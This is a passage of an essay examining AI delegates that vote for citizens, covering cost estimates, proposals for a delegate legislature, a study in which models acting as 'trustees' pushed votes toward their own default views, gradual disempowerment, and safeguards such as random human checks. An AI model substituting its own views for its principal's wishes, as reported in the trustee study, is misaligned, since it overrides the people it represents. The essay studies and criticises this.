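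Surveying random samples would cost less than 1% as much as running the delegates. Asking 2,400 people about each of the 100 decisions would cost $48 million a year, assuming $200 per person to find, interview and pay them.

These sums leave out the principals' time. Interviewing 5 billion people for 24 minutes each would take 2 billion hours. Checking each decision for two minutes would then take them almost 17 billion hours a year, or more than three hours per person. Valued at $5 an hour, the checking alone would cost about $83 billion a year, more than 14 times as much as running the models. If most people skipped the checking, as most of Habermolt's users seem to, the system would be much cheaper, but their delegates' errors would go uncorrected.

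## A legislature of millions of delegates

Running delegates for billions of people would take little money compared with the time it would take from the people they represent. Some writers would let those delegates make laws. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders imagine a legislature in which everyone has a personal delegate, and millions of these delegates debate bills and vote on them.

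A delegate would vote without asking when its principal's past behaviour made the answer clear. It would ask questions when it was unsure. On the issues its principal cared about most, it could ask for the principal's own opinion and vote. Schneier and Sanders present this as speculation, and as the last of several steps starting with software that only advises people on how to vote.

### What such a legislature could do better

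Most ballot measures allow only a yes or no vote. A popular idea can fail because of a small flaw in its wording, and its supporters may then wait years for another chance. Legislators, by contrast, can amend a bill and vote again. AI delegates could also propose amendments, such as adding the treatment option missing from Proposition 132.

Schneier and Sanders also hope for wider participation, since poorer people now vote less often and a delegate would do most of the work of taking part. Minorities could gain too. A group that makes up 30% of the voters in each of ten districts may elect none of the ten representatives, while personal delegates would give it 30% of the votes in the legislature. It would still lose whenever the other 70% agreed, but could decide the outcome when they were divided.

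They suggest that laws might also become more stable, because a law that fits what people want is harder to overturn. That does not follow when majority preferences are circular, as they were with the three voters in the Colorado tax example. Delegates that could vote at any time might keep replacing one tax law with another. Existing legislatures avoid this partly by being slow. A delegate legislature would also need some way to slow down, such as a minimum period before anyone could reopen a question.

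Delegates could also speak for those who have no vote, such as children, animals and future generations. Schneier and Sanders would let these delegates debate but not vote, and point out that hundreds of jurisdictions already recognise "rights of nature". But a forest can't be interviewed or correct a mistake, so somebody has to decide what is good for it and write that into the delegate's instructions. The delegate is then a trustee, and nobody can check its judgement with the forest.

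### How a million delegates could debate

If a million delegates each wrote 50 words, every delegate would have 50 million words to read. Anthis and colleagues, whose agents argued over budgets in small groups, suggest small committees that pass their proposals to other committees for revision. With ten delegates per committee, six layers of committees would be enough to get from a million delegates to one proposal.

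Layers can distort the result. If each committee took a majority vote and sent only the outcome upwards, a proposal would need six votes out of ten at each layer. It could then win with as few as 46,656 supporters (6⁶), less than 5% of the million. Those supporters would have to be concentrated in the right committees, which is extremely unlikely if delegates are assigned at random. A final vote by all the delegates would prevent such a result.

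Debate also rewards some styles of arguing. In the simulated budget discussions, agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Giving figures helped too, though honest figures helped more than exaggerated ones. Anthis and colleagues propose a "speaking budget", for example ten turns that a delegate can use at any time. They haven't tested it, and it wouldn't reduce the advantage of being uncooperative. In their experiment with 746 people, 80% were at least moderately worried that someone would manipulate such a system.

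Schneier and Sanders also worry that a delegate might misunderstand its principal, misdescribe a measure, lean towards the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. To catch errors, they would have the delegate guess its principal's answers to new questions, real or invented, and then check its guesses with the principal. Each correction would teach the delegate when to ask and the principal how far to trust it. Their deepest worry is that people would lose the habit of governing themselves. They also allow that people may end up wanting AI only to help them deliberate and reach agreement.

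### Delegates as a protection against losing influence

Another argument for delegates is that people may lose influence without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government funded by taxes on wages depends on its workers. If AI did most of the work and the government taxed the profits instead, it would have little reason to represent its citizens, even if elections continued. Organisations that kept people in charge would also be slower than rivals that didn't, so competition would push people out of one decision after another.

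Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that advocate for people's interests with high fidelity and can keep up with this competition among the possible remedies, but they do not offer a design. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence.

Delegates could help with the part of the problem caused by speed and volume. If a planning office's software approved 1,000 applications a day, residents' delegates could comment on all of them, which no resident could do. But delegates can't restore the leverage people lose when others no longer need their work. A strike hurts an employer because the employer needs the labour. A government that needed nothing from its citizens could ignore their delegates' votes or change the rules for counting them.

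Delegates are themselves software taking over human thought, so unfaithful ones would speed up the loss they were meant to prevent. Even faithful ones might not prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it could leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural shifts. If AI-generated media gradually changed what people wanted, accurate delegates would immediately write the change into law.

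All this assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people nearly everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for relying on uninterrupted progress. If progress stalled, the defensive argument would weaken, and the case for delegates would rest mainly on the shortage of attention.

### Following wishes or judging interests

What people say they want is not always in their interest, and political thinkers have long disagreed about which of the two a representative should follow. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Political theorists call a representative who follows his own judgment a trustee, and one who votes as the constituents would a delegate. The term "AI delegate" has a broader meaning here.

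An agent that followed Kellee Morris's summer interview would have voted yes on Proposition 132. A trustee might have voted no, reasoning that a law that makes people afraid to call for help endangers families like hers. An agent could also vote as she would after hearing both sides. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar approach for AI in general in 2004. He called it "extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Voting this way respects her values more than a trustee would, but nobody can check whether the agent predicted her vote correctly unless she actually hears both sides.

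Suyash Fulay, who also led the proposal for shareholder delegates, tested what happens when a language model judges people's interests instead of predicting their votes. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans, and four models voted on their behalf. Some proposals were on subjects where experts largely agree (carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination). Others were on contested subjects such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage.

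In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no, in each of six five-year periods. The total for each choice was

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅,

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The model's vote went to the choice with the higher total. (In a simpler version, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score.)

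In an invented example, a tax that hurts someone at first and helps them later scores 40, 45, 55, 60, 65 and 70 for "yes" over six periods, and 55, 55, 50, 50, 45 and 45 for "no". If α is 1, all periods count equally and "yes" wins 335 to 300. If α is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before, and "no" wins about 105 to 90.

On the subjects where experts agree, giving more weight to the long term generally moved votes towards the experts' position. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its answers on modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

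On contested proposals, votes moved towards the model's own default, which the researchers found by asking each model for its view without describing a voter. The table shows how often votes on these proposals matched that default.

| Voters | Predicting the vote | Judging long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| All, with Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| All, with Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| All, with GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
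| All, with GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average. In a delegate legislature, that shift would make the vote on a disputed question nearly unanimous even though no voter had changed their mind.

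The gain on the expert subjects also can't show that the models reasoned their way to the better-informed vote. Every model's default already agreed with the experts on all five subjects, so a drift towards the default alone would produce both results.

Some of the shift among Republican and poorer voters might be justified, since people can misjudge what is good for them. But the scores measured how well off a person would be, so an agent would probably vote yes for someone who would gain from a policy but opposes it on principle. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could say whether a vote had served them. Fulay and colleagues want designers to tell users if an agent will exercise this kind of judgement, and warn that its widespread use would give the companies behind the models a great deal of power.

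An agent can use its judgement to advise the person it represents and leave the decision to them. It could tell Morris how the measure affects judges' discretion, ask whether that changes her mind, and then vote according to her answer.

### Permission to vote

Accurately predicting a person's vote does not give an AI delegate the right to cast it, just as it does not give a man the right to cast his wife's. A legislature that enrolled everyone automatically would be counting votes that nobody had agreed to.

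The natural reply is that people can give permission, as shareholders do when they appoint a proxy, although no known public election accepts software in that role. Many people might be willing. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. (It did not ask about personal delegates.)

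The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that permission is not enough. She was writing about experts and randomly selected assemblies, but her argument also applies to AI. She objects to what she calls politically blind deference, in which people have no reason to expect that the agent's decisions will match the ones they would make themselves if they thought about the matter with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly in this sense. Blind deference remains undemocratic even if people choose it freely and can take it back. Citizens who authorised a dictator would not be living in a democracy just because they could change their minds later.

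Lafont does not object to delegation as such. People who know nothing about a technical question can leave it to someone else without deferring blindly, as long as they have reason to think that this person shares their aims. The agent's cleverness is not a sufficient reason to defer to it. A Republican who chose an AI trustee because it knew more than he did would still be deferring blindly if, for all he knew, it would vote against his aims.

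By this test, fidelity matters after all, because evidence of it gives a principal a reason to expect agreement. Such evidence is hard to get. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that people struggle to assess the quality of potential delegates. Participants in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment picked the more accurate agent about as often as they would have by chance. A principal could answer 20 questions privately and compare the answers with the delegate's. But if 16 matched, the delegate's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and its accuracy on a new subject might fall outside that range.

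### Taking part

Even a perfectly accurate delegate would leave its principal out of the debate. Schneier and Sanders draw on Aristotle to explain why this matters. People form their political preferences through education, discussion and argument, rather than arriving with finished ones for software to discover. They also describe a feedback loop in which people start to believe the delegate's account of their views and lose their own convictions. Gudiño-Rosero calls a related danger political deskilling. If people trust their digital twins to vote correctly, they have less reason to understand what they are voting for.

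Lechterman applies the point to Hidalgo's augmented democracy. Public debate helps people separate their considered views from impulses and prejudices, and a system that processes existing preferences skips this step. He also reports an argument that people would feel alienated from even good laws if these did not come from their own agency, though he adds that many might accept this alienation in exchange for much less injustice.

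Lafont's reason doesn't depend on whether debate improves anyone's views. Laws coerce people, so those who support a law owe the people under it a justification that takes their concerns seriously. She compares this to a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. The mother may be certain he is wrong, but she still owes him reasons he could come to accept. In a delegate legislature, the delegates would exchange the reasons, and the people on the losing side might learn only the result.

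People's views may still develop when a delegate speaks for them. Anthis and colleagues asked participants to divide a budget before and after each process. Their answers changed by 15.4 percentage points on average when they joined the discussion themselves, and by 13.9 points when an agent interviewed them and argued for them. The interview and the result may therefore account for much of the change. But the study had no control group that answered twice without a process in between, so part of both changes may be random. Also, participants who joined the discussion themselves debated with AI agents rather than fellow citizens.

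Most participants preferred to speak for themselves, and one felt they had no agency "despite the short interview". But participants overall rated the two processes about equally fair, and they split evenly when asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among people.

Defenders of delegates can answer that most people don't take part now. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes present politics as a "paradigm of deference", in which people vote every few years while officials and experts make the daily decisions. According to the essay, AI deepens this deference. Schneier and Sanders find the same fact more reassuring, since people who already leave most decisions to institutions would only be going one step further. A delegate that reported the best argument against its principal's view before each important vote might even leave some people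 more involved than they are today, though it would have to compete for their attention.

Making votes easier can also weaken debate. Altman, a political scientist who studies direct democracy, warns of "automated plebiscites" in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026). Launching a citizens' initiative now takes organisers years of persuading people, but AI could cut the drafting and signature-gathering to days. In his invented example, a mass deportation law starts as a hashtag and reaches the ballot this way. Opponents campaign against it, but large numbers of AI-generated personas drown them out, and it passes with 58% of the vote. If delegates also cast the votes, there might be no campaign at all.

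### Answering for a vote

If a legislature passes a bad law, voters can remove the members who supported it. Lechterman points out that elected politicians have to compete for approval, which in principle makes them accountable to all their constituents equally. In a legislature of delegates, no member is accountable to everyone in this way. Each principal can correct or replace only their own delegate, and changing one delegate out of a million leaves the law in force.

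Legislators vote in public because they make laws for everyone else, while ordinary voters cast secret ballots and don't answer for their votes. A delegate legislature would make every citizen a legislator who votes in secret. Publishing the votes would restore some accountability, but it would also expose principals to pressure from employers and vote buyers.

Responsibility for mistakes would also be hard to assign. Suppose a law passed with 51% support, and an audit later found that one company's model had recorded 3% of all principals as supporters when they were opponents, so true support was 48%. The principals would never have seen the votes, the company could say they were free to check (though few users of Habermolt ever correct their agents), and the election office would only have counted what it received. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns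 that AI can make public decisions harder to understand, question and hold accountable.

Assigning duties in advance could solve part of this. A law could make companies responsible for testing their models on each group of voters, require the election office to publish independent audits, and cancel any result whose margin is smaller than the errors found. People would then have somebody to blame for a faulty count, but not for a bad law that passed on a correct count.

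### Advice, vetoes and random checks

These objections are strongest against binding votes. Suppose delegates approve a law by 55% to 45%, although only 45% of their principals want it. If the vote is binding, the law takes effect and no one may ever discover the error. That risk may be acceptable for a housing cooperative's small repairs, where members have answered similar questions before and can reverse a mistake, but it is much harder to accept for a criminal law.

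If the vote is only advice, elected legislators see the 55%, make the decision and answer for it. After building and attacking such systems, Gudiño-Rosero similarly concludes that people should not hand political decisions to autonomous AI, and that humans must control how twins are built and interpreted, not just give final approval. If personal twins prove too hard to govern safely, he suggests modelling elected representatives from their public records instead, which would need no private data about citizens. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* would limit AI further, to helping citizens express their views and understand each other's.

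Wrong advice can still do harm, because legislators may treat the 55% as a reliable poll. Advice also offers little protection in the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, where officials no longer need to listen.

With a veto, the delegates' law takes effect unless enough people demand a public vote. Altman describes citizen-initiated votes as potential "safety valves" in a democracy. The US Congress passes about 150 laws a year, so if people challenged one in 50, they would have three extra votes a year. But somebody has to notice a bad law before people can challenge it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI could notify people when lawmaking affects something they care about, which would bring much of the benefit without replacing anyone's participation. However, a delegate that has misunderstood its principal may also misjudge which laws to mention. People could also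 use cheap AI campaigns to challenge every law, and voters would again face more votes than they have time for.

Random human checks do not depend on anyone noticing. The election office would ask a random sample of people to study the law and vote on it themselves. With 1,000 people, the sample would show about 45% support, give or take three points, clearly below the delegates' 55%. The office could then suspend the law and call a public vote. If an attacker altered the results on 20 laws, and the office checked one law in 20 at random, it would have a 64% chance of checking at least one of the altered results. A sample this small can't settle a vote of 51% to 49%, so very close results would need a public vote anyway.

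Lafont would object if the sample made the final decision, because everyone else would then be deferring blindly to a random group instead of to software. She prefers that such groups support wider participation rather than hold power of their own. A sample that can only send a law back to the voters comes close to what she wants, especially if its members publish their reasons for disagreeing with the delegates.
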